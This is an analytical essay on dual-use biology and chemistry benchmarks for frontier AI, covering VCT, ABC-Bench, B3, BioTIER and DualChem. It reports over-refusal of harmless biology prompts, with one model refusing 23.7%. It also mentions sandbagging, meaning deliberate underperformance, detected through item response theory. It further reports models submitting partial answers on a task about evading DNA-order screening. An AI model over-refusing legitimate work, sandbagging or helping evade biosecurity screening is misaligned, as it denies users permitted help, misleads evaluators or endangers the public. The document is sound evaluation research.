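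Editions and settings differ between the columns, so a gap of a few points between columns means little. The text-only VCT scores can't be compared with scores on the full set. But models that anyone can download also score far above the expert averages.

MBCT covers routine methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. It is the least alarming of the tests, and it helps show whether a high virology score reflects knowledge specific to virology or general laboratory knowledge. HPCT focuses on work with human pathogens that experts chose because of their potential for misuse, including influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. Both tests use VCT's format of four to ten statements but have no images.

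WCB tests knowledge that SecureBio expects only a handful of specialists in the world to have. The model writes free-form answers, and a grader checks them against a list of points that must appear and errors that must not. Reflection AI used three language models as graders and took the majority verdict. SecureBio ranks GPT-5.5 above every human expert on WCB except one, who answered only two questions. A score on so few questions is mostly luck, so percentiles based on such scores need some caution.

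Refusals also complicate these results. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the HPCT questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the questions. Those a model answers may well be easier or more innocent than those it refuses, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest.

The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench, replaces questions with practical tasks. The model acts as an agent that can run code and use software over many steps. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces three tasks. Fragment Design involves dividing a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could put back together. Screening Evasion tests whether an agent could get a sequence past the checks meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes a program for a laboratory robot. SecureBio describes the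 benchmark as covering both wet-lab tasks and in silico ones, which need only a computer, but its test of GPT-5.5 gave the models a simulator of the robot.

Like other leading models, GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on ABC-Bench. It fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at Screening Evasion, but SecureBio found that it usually still submitted a partially correct answer in those attempts, so it would be wrong to count them as safe refusals.

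In Reflection AI's results on the two DNA tasks, scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. On Screening Evasion, its model Beam averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% counting only the best of three attempts at each sequence. Someone who can tell a good attempt from a bad one would get closer to the higher figure. On Fragment Design, 11 of the 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once in three tries, and three models succeeded in every completed attempt.

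### Saturation and the questions that still matter

Fragment Design is saturated, at least for these models, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish the best ones. The question sets are not yet saturated, but models' scores on them are clustering. On HPCT, the five leading models with public weights scored within one percentage point of each other, and on MBCT five models scored between 51.8% and 52.3%. These models may still differ in capability, because similar averages can hide differences on individual questions.

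Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the properties of each question along with the ability of each candidate. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes difficulty. Evaluators look for the values of a, b and θ that best fit a grid of right and wrong answers from many models.

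If two models have abilities of 2 and 3, and a is 1.5, the weaker model succeeds on an easy question (b = −1) 98.9% of the time and the stronger one 99.8%. On a hard question (b = 2.5), they succeed 32% and 68% of the time. The hard question is therefore much more useful for telling the two models apart.

Suppose a test has 80 of these easy questions and 20 of the hard ones. The weaker model scores 85.5% and the stronger one 93.4%. The total rises by only about eight points on a test the weaker model had nearly saturated, even though the success rate on the hard questions has more than doubled.

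Under the theory, a question contributes a²P(1 − P) to the estimate of a model's ability. For the weaker model, this is 0.024 on the easy question and 0.49 on the hard one, so the hard question contributes about as much as 20 easy ones. A question far too hard for the model contributes as little as one far too easy.

A question can be difficult and still be nearly useless for separating models. If the hard question were badly worded and had an a of only 0.3, the two models would answer it correctly 46% and 54% of the time. When weak models do better than strong ones on a question, its a is negative, which is a good reason to check the answer key.

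*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) applies this method to dual-use biology benchmarks and also classifies the tasks to find out what AI can do now that it couldn't do before. It concludes that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a frontier of tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are theoretically relevant to real-world risks.

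Part of this result follows almost by arithmetic, because once models get 99% on the easy tasks, further progress can only appear on the hard ones. More importantly, the hard tasks where models are improving are also the ones that the classification links to danger. That link rests on a theory about which skills an attacker needs, and a statistical fit to right and wrong answers can't confirm it. Even so, the finding is a reason to worry even when average scores level off.

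In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which concern behaviour such as refusing and telling the truth rather than biology. For several of those benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score if the evaluator chose each question based on the model's previous answers. Using so few questions would also limit leaks from a private test, because each evaluation would expose only about ten of the 322 questions. They also used the method to detect simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose, because failing easy questions while passing hard ones is very unlikely under the formula.

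A single ability score is often too simple, though. Most VCT questions include an image, so a model might score higher by getting better at reading photographs without learning any virology. BenchMIRT, built by the research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities at once from the same answers, and a similar method would suit VCT.

A value of θ alone can't define a danger threshold, because the formula contains only the difference between θ and b. Adding 5 to every model's ability and every question's difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 3 has no meaning by itself. An official who wanted a limit on this scale would have to tie it to particular tasks, for example by naming a set that no model may solve more than half the time. The official would also need evidence that an attacker has to complete those tasks.

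## B3 and BioTIER: grading how much an answer would help an attacker

The Virology Capabilities Test counts every correct answer equally, so a score of 52% doesn't show whether the model explained a routine mistake or solved a problem that would otherwise delay an attack. An official enforcing a danger threshold needs to know which answers are unacceptable and how many of them the model gave.

Two projects have tried to grade degrees of danger. For the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), by the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, experts grade a model's answers. In SecureBio's BioTIER, the questions are graded instead, and the test records whether the model answers them. Both cover only biology, while DualChem, the US testing centre's benchmark, rates severity in chemistry.

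### From an attack to a list of prompts

B3 came out of the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which three papers set out in December 2025. The first, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), argues that existing benchmarks consist of unconnected questions and neglect both less skilled attackers and the non-biological parts of an attack, such as avoiding detection.

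The team's own framework starts with the attack. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide it into nine categories and 27 smaller elements, and then listed 117 tasks an attacker might have to carry out. Each task leads to queries, the things an attacker might need to find out, and each query leads to prompts, the exact words someone would type into a model. The team calls the result a schema rather than a chain because attackers can take different routes and go back to earlier stages.

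A state weapons programme and a small group of extremists would ask a chatbot very different things, so seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote the queries, with at least three people working on each task. Ackerman and colleagues care about unskilled attackers because they are more likely to try and have more to gain from help. One drawback of including them is that a beginner's dangerous question may be identical to a student's innocent one. The writers produced 2,991 queries, which the team cut to 1,361 by merging duplicates and dropping any that were unclear, easy to answer without AI, or about terrorism in general. The team withheld the ordered list of tasks, which could serve as a blueprint.

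In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned this structure into a test. They collected over 7,000 candidate prompts by having people write them online, running red-team exercises and searching existing benchmarks. They kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, checking for uplift and controlling quality.

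Like VCT's filter, the uplift check removes prompts that are easy to answer with ordinary search tools. The team kept a prompt if any of four conditions held: the information might not be online, the question needed more analysis than a simple search allows, a search gave a wrong answer, or finding everything would have taken a long time, possibly several hours. The last condition is a rather weak reason to keep a prompt, because someone who spends months planning an attack can spend several hours searching. Ackerman and colleagues reply that finding information much faster is itself a form of uplift. That is true, but it is less uplift than supplying information the attacker could never have found.

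B3 also names bacteria with a history as weapons, while other tests use harmless relatives. A model's training data may include little about laboratory work with a tightly controlled bacterium and a great deal about its military history. The model's answers about a relative could therefore overstate or understate how much it would help with the controlled bacterium. This is a good objection to using relatives, including the proposal to test models on *B. thuringiensis*. B3 can use the real names partly because it has no answer key that could leak.

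B3's funding seems to have come from the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports in its announcement *Latest from the FMF* that it supported "novel virology and bacterial biothreat benchmarks" through its work with the AI Safety Fund. The announcement lists VCT among them, and B3 fits the description of the bacterial one. But the link is an inference, because the first and third B3 papers name no funder.

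### Fifteen experts and one unnamed model

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried B3 on one open-source model. They don't name the model, because it refused only about 8% of the prompts, in a test set up to keep refusals low. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations graded 942 answers. Each expert graded between 200 and 400, an average of roughly three to six grades per answer.

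The experts rated each answer's accuracy and completeness from 0 to 10, its novelty from 0 to 5, and the chance that a user would accept it from 0 to 100. They also rated how dangerous the answer would be if anyone could read it, from 0 to 10. The team took the median grade for each answer and counted how many medians reached 6, its threshold for a cautious evaluator, or 8, its threshold for a more tolerant one.

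| Rating | Average | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The answers were mostly right but often left out necessary steps. A test of accuracy alone would have made this model look alarming, but the experts' average danger rating was between "almost certainly safe" and "probably safe" on their scale. However, they rated one answer in twenty 8 or higher for danger, which the average does not show.

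Ackerman and colleagues also combine the ratings into a composite score, which rises with novelty and falls when users would probably reject the answer or when the model often refuses. The average composite was about 33, well under the cautious threshold of 55. They convert the shares of answers above each threshold into letter grades. The model got a B+ overall from the cautious evaluator and an A− from the tolerant one, and Ackerman and colleagues judged its risk relatively low. They suggest that a developer could base release decisions on the grade, for instance by holding a model back if its cautious grade fell to C or lower.

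These grades are too generous for that purpose. In the pilot, a model got an A for danger from the tolerant evaluator if fewer than 10% of its answers scored 8 or higher, so a model could give one seriously dangerous answer in eleven and still get an A.

The B+ is also doubtful. It depends partly on the share of answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete. The paper reports that share as 47.6% overall but between 76% and 94% in each of the nine categories. These figures can't all be right, because the overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. If the category figures are correct, one of the three grades behind the B+ should be an F instead of a C.

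The pilot measured uplift only indirectly, on the assumption that a good answer would help an attacker if a search engine had failed to provide one. Nobody tried to use the answers. The framework papers acknowledge other limits. B3 covers only bacteria, and it leaves out models that control laboratory equipment or specialised biological software. As far as the team knows, nobody involved has planned a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. The team recommends using benchmarks alongside red teaming.

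### BioTIER and the cost of refusing

Grading hundreds of long answers takes a lot of expert time. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses expert judgement to prepare the questions instead, so that each new model's answers need only an automatic check. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review.

The prompts fall into three tiers. The most dangerous, Catastrophe Avoidance, has 249 prompts on a narrow band of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. SecureBio wants developers to remove this material from training data and wants models to refuse it to practically everyone. Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts on methods with notable potential for misuse that verified scientists should still be able to ask about. The 144 prompts in Related Biology are harmless, and a model should answer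 all of them. A question about a contaminated PCR would belong in this tier, as would high-level questions about risky subjects. SecureBio deliberately placed 60 of the 144 close to the boundary.

SecureBio ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Refusal rates on the two dangerous tiers ranged from 5.6% for the most permissive model to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model with public weights refused less than half the time. Nearly every model performed poorly on one theme, which SecureBio does not name, and most answered every prompt in it.

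Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused 23.7% of the harmless prompts (about 34 of 144), more than any other model. Most of the 52 models refused less than 2%. Sonnet's mistaken refusals clustered near the boundary, and if all of them fell among the 60 boundary prompts, it refused more than half of those. Somebody who teaches biosafety or studies epidemics would notice these refusals far more than a student of cell biology.

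How often a model refuses harmless questions depends heavily on which questions are chosen. On BioTIER, Claude Opus 4.8 refused between 10% and 14% of them. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a preprint by Mahato (2026), reports that the same model refused 33.1% of the legitimate biology questions in another collection, and that Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%. Two models from other companies refused none.

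Refusal rates also change after release. SecureBio tested four models again on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and the same grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

If a government had approved GPT-5.5 based on its May result, that figure would have been 15 points out of date within weeks. Gemini's result is more encouraging because it refused far more of the dangerous prompts in July, while its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. Stricter safeguards therefore don't always make a model much less useful to ordinary users.

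The main refusal score is flawed as a basis for a threshold because it gives prompts in the two dangerous tiers equal weight. A model that refused all 249 prompts in the top tier and answered all 149 in the middle tier would score 63%. A model that refused all the middle-tier prompts but answered 147 of the top-tier ones would get the same score. Reporting the tiers separately would solve this, and the data already exist.

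BioTIER also doesn't distinguish dangerous answers from useless ones. A model that replies to a top-tier prompt with confident nonsense fails just as it would with a correct and detailed reply. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the score as an upper limit on access to information, and they plan to start grading the quality of answers. The charitable funders Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving paid for the work, and several AI companies contributed to its costs. According to the paper, the funders had no say in the design or the analysis.

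### Ten answers with the same average

Suppose that two models each get ten questions about the dairy's secret blue cheese, and experts rate every answer from 0 to 10 by how much of the secret it gives away. Model A gives ten faint hints, each rated 1. Model B gives away nothing in nine answers and the full recipe in the tenth. An evaluator could sum up the ratings in several ways, including a severity-weighted score that squares each rating *s* before averaging:

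severity-weighted score = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ².

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Severity-weighted score | 1 | 10 |
| Share of answers at 8 or above | 0% | 10% |
| Maximum | 1 | 10 |

The two models would pose different dangers to the dairy, and every rule except the mean gives them different scores. Squaring the ratings makes one answer rated 10 count as much as a hundred rated 1. A steeper rule that doubled the weight with each step up the scale would make it count as much as 512. Someone has to choose a rule before the test, and the choice depends on how much worse they judge a severe answer to be.

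Another advantage of the maximum is that adding harmless questions doesn't lower it. If the evaluator adds ninety such questions and model B gives nothing away in any of them, its mean drops to 0.1, its severity-weighted score to 1 and its share of severe answers to 1%. Model B has still revealed the recipe, but only the maximum still shows it. Under a rule based on any kind of average, adding easy questions makes a model look safer, so the question set has to stay fixed.

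But a maximum is very sensitive to grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly rates a harmless answer as severe 1% of the time, at least one false alarm is practically certain over 942 answers. Taking the median of three graders whose mistakes are independent cuts the chance to about one in four, which is still high for a rule that could stop a release. A sensible compromise would be to send every answer rated 8 or above to a second panel and set the danger threshold as a number of confirmed severe answers, which could be one for the worst category.

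### Whether graders agree

Any such rule needs graders who recognise the same answers as severe, and the B3 pilot doesn't show that they do. Ackerman and colleagues discarded any grade that was more than a quarter of the scale away from the median, and they report no measure of agreement. They say that discarding these grades moved the medians by less than 2%, but the grades could still be informative. If two microbiologists rate an answer 3 and a specialist in covert operations rates it 9, the specialist may have made a mistake or may be the only one to have seen the danger. They mention a Delphi process as a remedy, which would bring the experts' grades closer together but take more time and money.

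Simple percentages of agreement would be misleading here because severe answers are rare. Suppose two graders each mark 5 answers out of 100 as severe, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100 answers, which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

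Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these graders agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

BioTIER uses three small language models to vote on whether a reply contains the information the user asked for. They were unanimous on about 96% of the replies they judged. Since refusals and answers are both common, that figure is more meaningful than the 92% in the example. But deciding whether a reply contains an answer is much easier than deciding how dangerous the answer is.

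Automated graders do badly at the harder task. Mahato tested three families of language models on 7,200 judgements about the content of biology answers, using edits whose correct effect on the grade was known. For example, deleting relevant content should lower the grade, and changing only the format should not affect it. No grader met the criteria Mahato had set in advance. In a follow-up, graders did better when they judged one criterion at a time and chose from a few ordered levels instead of giving a precise number. A severity grade that could block a release still needs human experts.

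### Harmless answers that add up

If each of Model A's ten faint hints covers a different step of making the cheese, a patient reader could end up with most of the recipe, even though the model looks safe under every rule in the table.

Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that a model might fail three-quarters of a benchmark's questions while the quarter it gets right amounts to fairly complete instructions for one task. They propose grouping the prompts to address this. In their example, 100 questions are sorted into ten equal groups that each measure a different aspect of risk. One model answers 40 correctly, four in every group, while another answers 50 correctly, getting everything right in five groups and nothing in the rest. The totals are similar, but the models pose quite different risks. If each group were a task instead, the second model could guide somebody through five tasks from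 start to finish, while the first might not complete any.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's tests of AI agents, similarly recommends tasks that match the steps of a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path.

The B3 pilot doesn't fully apply this idea. Its software assigned answers to experts in random batches, so no expert judged all the answers to one task together. The results are also broken down no further than the nine broad categories. BioTIER puts each question in a new conversation, and SecureBio has not yet tested how models behave when a user approaches a subject gradually.

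Marshall and colleagues found that an attacker would gain few extra answers by using several models. The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding more models raised the total only to 388. They conclude that developers need a common minimum standard, since one company's strict refusals protect little when a comparably capable model will answer. But the permissive models are mostly older, smaller or open-weight, so they may not be comparably capable, and BioTIER doesn't record whether their answers were any good.

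A more direct test would be to give a panel all of a model's answers to one task and ask how much of the task a reader could complete with them. B3 already has the structure for this, and the panel would judge 117 bundles of answers instead of 942 separate answers. The bundles would have to stay secret, like other sensitive questions with answers.

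## The US testing centre and DualChem, its chemistry benchmark with Scale AI

B3 and BioTIER can show how dangerous a model's answers are, but someone still has to act on the results. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the testing centre at NIST, which wrote the draft guidance on misuse and released the chemistry benchmark DualChem with Scale AI in October 2026. The centre was first called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

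### How the centre got its mandate

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a dual-use foundation model partly by what it could help people do. Its first example was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report the results of the model's safety tests to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make such weapons and how AI might help counter them.

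The computing limits determined who had to report; they were not danger thresholds. The order specified no test result that would keep a model off the market. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

By then the institute had access to models through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which didn't depend on the order. EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, a wiki page, dates both agreements to 29 August 2024.

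A national security memorandum of October 2024 was more specific about testing. It made the institute the companies' main point of contact and gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before release, if the companies cooperated. The tests had to cover whether a model could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, and the memorandum also called for plans for classified tests in both areas. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it was to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer, which did not have to act on them.

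NIST specialises in measurement, and other agencies hold most of the government's knowledge of weapons. So in November 2024 NIST set up and chaired a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy brought in ten of its national laboratories.

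The Trump administration changed the institute's name and tone but kept the testing. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the renamed centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Its new mandate was to run unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks, including those in biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, put the centre in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, alongside agencies with expertise in chemical, biological and other weapons.

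The centre needed contractors for some of the expertise. Signature Science (2025), a Texas company, announced that the centre had selected it to develop benchmarks for the chemical and biological capabilities and safety of frontier models. The centre can place orders of up to $3 million under the arrangement, though such agreements don't guarantee any work.

According to NIST, the centre also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, in April 2026. It needed no permission because anyone can download the model. For models that stay on a company's servers, the centre depends on voluntary agreements, and new ones in May 2026 brought the total to five companies. Another agreement, with the General Services Administration, covers evaluation when the federal government buys AI systems. This may be the closest the centre has to real leverage, since the government can refuse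 to buy a model even if it can't stop its release.

Under its newest name, the centre is still industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now calls "commercial SI systems". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre cannot force a company to submit a model or to withhold one from release.

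No US body has published a pass mark for biology or chemistry, so officials reading a test report would have to decide for themselves whether the result was bad. The executive order set limits on computing, the memorandum listed subjects to test, and the centre's draft guidance leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The institute published its first pre-deployment tests jointly with the UK's AI Safety Institute. The report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024, and the one on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both covered biology, cyber capabilities and software development.

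For biology, the US side drew on LAB-Bench, a public set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions by the research organisation FutureHouse. The questions cover ordinary research tasks, such as reading figures in papers, finding mistakes in protocols and handling DNA and protein sequences. The evaluators compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They later compared o1 with all four models.

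Without tools, the upgraded Sonnet did about as well as the comparison models in most categories, and human experts still outperformed all the models in most of them. The models were strongest at working with DNA and protein sequences.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because "about as well" is a loose description. On a category of 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of nine points either way, so two models could get similar scores and still differ considerably in ability. LAB-Bench also measures skills that are useful in ordinary biology, so its questions are about as distant a proxy for weapons-related ability as the contaminated PCR example.

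The two institutes called the findings preliminary, said they had worked with limited time and resources, and warned that longer testing could change the conclusions. They also didn't say whether either model was safe to release.

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet about four weeks before the joint report was made public, and OpenAI released o1 about two weeks before the second report. The companies had access to the findings earlier, but since no result would have counted as a failure, it is hard to see what the findings could have changed.

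### Why chemistry needs a test of its own

Policy documents tend to mention chemical and biological weapons together. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for separating them. One reader doubted that chemical weapons could do harm on a vast scale. The reply concedes that a pathogen can multiply by spreading from person to person, whereas the harm from most chemicals depends on how much somebody makes and releases. But it argues that this difference makes scale especially important in chemistry, where many relevant compounds wouldn't normally count as chemical weapons.

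If every infected person infects two others, one case becomes 2,047 after ten rounds of infection, without anyone producing more of the pathogen. An attacker using a chemical would need, very roughly, 2,047 times as much of it to do 2,047 times as much harm.

A chemistry benchmark should therefore test whether a model can help make a substance in quantity, which is a separate skill from making it once. For example, a student who has made one good bar of soap in a beaker doesn't yet know how to make a tonne. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds a thousand times as much mixture but has only a hundred times as much wall for heat to escape through. Mixing, temperature control and storage all become engineering problems, and questions about making one bar won't show whether a model can solve them.

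Chemical and biological weapons also differ in the materials they require. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three schedules, and its members have to declare production and use above set quantities. Many governments also control sales of precursors, the ingredients for making a prohibited chemical. Even if a model explains a reaction perfectly, its user may not have the ingredients. In biology, a small starting sample can be enough, because living things copy themselves.

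An attacker who needs more material also gives other people more chances to notice. If suppliers recognise one suspicious order in ten, each independently, the chance of catching at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, also has a permanent body with inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which published its own report on AI in March 2026.

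Chemical misuse is still a serious concern because chemical attacks are more common than attacks with pathogens, and frequent small harms can add up to as much as a rare large one. In an invented example, ten chemical attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of causing 20 casualties, would produce ten expected casualties a year. One biological attempt a century with a 1% chance of causing 100,000 casualties would produce the same number. If a model doubled the chance of success in each case, it would add ten expected casualties a year to both. But officials might see the chemical increase in police and hospital records within a few years, whereas the biological increase could go unnoticed for generations. Real incidents could therefore eventually help set a danger threshold for chemistry, but hardly one for biology.

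*Mind the Chemical Gap*, a proposal published on Substack, would build chemistry tests around detection. A model would get realistic fragments of public information, such as a customs anomaly, a picture of a facility or a chain of purchases, and have to pick out the ones that matter. The test would mix documented public cases, which would supply the right answers, with innocent cases that look similar. It would contain no hazardous information, so it could be open to everyone.

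The proposal scores models by precision and recall instead of accuracy, for good reason:

precision = true alarms / all alarms, and recall = true alarms / all real cases.

Suppose ten of 1,000 shipments are suspicious, and a model catches nine of them but wrongly flags 50 of the other 990. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 9/59, or 15%, so most of the inspections it prompted would be wasted. Its accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the 99% of a useless model that never raised an alarm. The proposal also asks for calibration, which means that about 70% of the shipments to which a model assigns a 70% chance of being suspicious are in fact suspicious.

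This would be a good test of whether AI can help an inspector. It can't replace a test of whether AI can help an attacker, where a high score would be a sign of danger rather than usefulness.

### Knowledge, awareness and refusal on the same questions

Earlier chemistry evaluations mostly measured knowledge on one set of questions and refusal on another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, for example, used three tests of chemical knowledge and two of refusal. It found that all the frontier models beat a human expert baseline of 43.3% on WMDP's chemistry questions, and that most of them complied with explicitly harmful requests. (The baseline is low, since the usual correction for guessing among four options implies that the experts knew about 24% of the answers.) Because the two kinds of test used different questions, they don't measure whether a model refuses the questions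 it can answer.

DualChem, the benchmark by Scale AI and the US centre, tests a model's knowledge, awareness of risk and refusals in one collection. Sehwag (2026), who led the research at Scale, explains in *Introducing DualChem* that it is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the centre signed in February 2025. The accompanying paper is *DualChem: Measuring LLM Uplift and Dual-Use Risk Awareness in Chemistry*. All the results below come from Scale, which sells evaluations.

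The government chose chemistry. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the company had asked which area of national security to start with. The centre and other government specialists then helped decide the scope and question categories.

Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked each one. The questions are meant to be ambiguous, so that either an honest researcher or someone planning harm could ask them. In FedScoop, Sehwag gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process that could produce either a good material or a bad one. A protein is an odd choice for a chemistry test, and it suggests that chemistry is harder to separate from biology than the case for separation implies.

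The categories Scale names are molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management, which it describes as laboratory chemistry. They don't include production in quantity or the purchase of controlled ingredients. If the full set has the same emphasis, DualChem measures the part of chemistry that most resembles biology and largely misses what makes chemical weapons different from biological ones.

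Scale has not published the questions because, as Fenkell told FedScoop, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Keeping them secret avoids WMDP's contamination problem, but it also means outside chemists can't check the answers.

Scale tested more than 30 models and also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. The announcement doesn't say whether the questions were multiple choice, which matters a lot for interpreting the scores. The last column of the table corrects the scores for guessing in the same way as before, assuming four options per question.

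| Who answered | Reported score | Share known, if four options |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | about 50% | 33% |
| Best models | about 67% | 56% |
| Chemistry graduates without a model | about 32% | 9% |
| Chemistry graduates with a model | about 48% | 31% |

With 600 questions, the margin of error on a model's score is about four points, so the best models really are better than the average one. Scores can still rise well above 67%, so DualChem should distinguish between stronger models for some time.

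The graduates gained 16 points, which Scale calls a meaningful capability gap. Their reported scores were one and a half times as high with a model, but the relative gain after correcting for guessing depends on how many options each question had. If there were four, the graduates went from knowing 9% of the answers to 31%, more than three times as much.

It depends even more on what the graduates could use without the model. FedScoop describes uplift as help beyond a person's existing knowledge, and by that standard a good textbook would provide uplift too. The announcement doesn't say whether the comparison allowed a search engine. If it didn't, some of the 16-point gain came from information the graduates could have found online.

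The announcement also doesn't give the number of participants, which affects the margin of error. If each of the two scores came from ten people answering ten questions each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, and a 16-point gain would be only just distinguishable from chance. With thirty people in each group, the margin would be about eight points. Both margins are too small because they treat each person's ten answers as independent.

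The graduates scored 48% with a model's help, close to the 50% that the average model scored alone. They may have copied what the model told them. If so, the human result adds little to the model's own score, and someone with no chemistry training might have done almost as well. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but a chemistry graduate isn't a novice. An untrained group would have made a much more informative comparison.

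### Seeing a risk and answering anyway

Scale also asked models to judge whether questions were dual-use. The models often identified the risk but still gave a substantive answer, and the announcement describes the link between recognising risk and refusing as weak. Sehwag told FedScoop that this surprised her most.

It may be less surprising than it sounds. Suppose a model rates 400 of the 600 questions as risky and refuses 50 in all:

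| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Rated risky | 40 | 360 |
| Rated harmless | 10 | 190 |

A common measure of the link between two yes-or-no variables is the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. With *a* and *b* for the numbers in the top row and *c* and *d* for those in the bottom row,

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Here φ is about 0.09, which is very weak. But because the model refuses so rarely, φ would be only 0.21 even if all 50 refusals had been for questions it rated as risky. These numbers are invented, and Scale may have used another measure, but most measures of correlation are limited in the same way when one outcome is rare.

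It is also often right to answer a dual-use question. If a model refused everything that looked dual-use in a set of deliberately ambiguous questions, it would refuse most working chemists.

Sehwag's more specific complaint to FedScoop is harder to dismiss. A sensible model would refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and answer more often in the reverse case, but Scale found no such pattern. This suggests that whatever triggers refusals, such as the presence of certain words, has little to do with the model's own assessment of the danger. A developer could improve that without making the model less useful, by shifting refusals to questions where the risk outweighs the benefit.

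Scale also found that the models' severity scores agreed only weakly with expert judgements, and that the agreement varied a lot from case to case. So even a model that acted consistently on its own ratings might refuse the wrong questions. How bad this is depends on how well the experts agreed among themselves. If two experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.5, a model that perfectly predicted the experts' shared view would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with any one of them. Agreement between experts was a problem in the B3 pilot too, and DualChem's ambiguous questions are likely to divide people more.

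Scale concludes that refusals alone may not be enough to handle dual-use chemistry. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't indicate what should replace them. One possibility is to treat verified users differently, as BioTIER's middle tier assumes. The announcement gives only averages. For a release decision, it would be more useful to know how many questions a model answered correctly among those that experts rated most severe. DualChem seems to have the data to calculate this, because it records accuracy, refusals and expert judgements of severity.

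DualChem has no pass mark. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could build similar tests "over and over again" in other fields.

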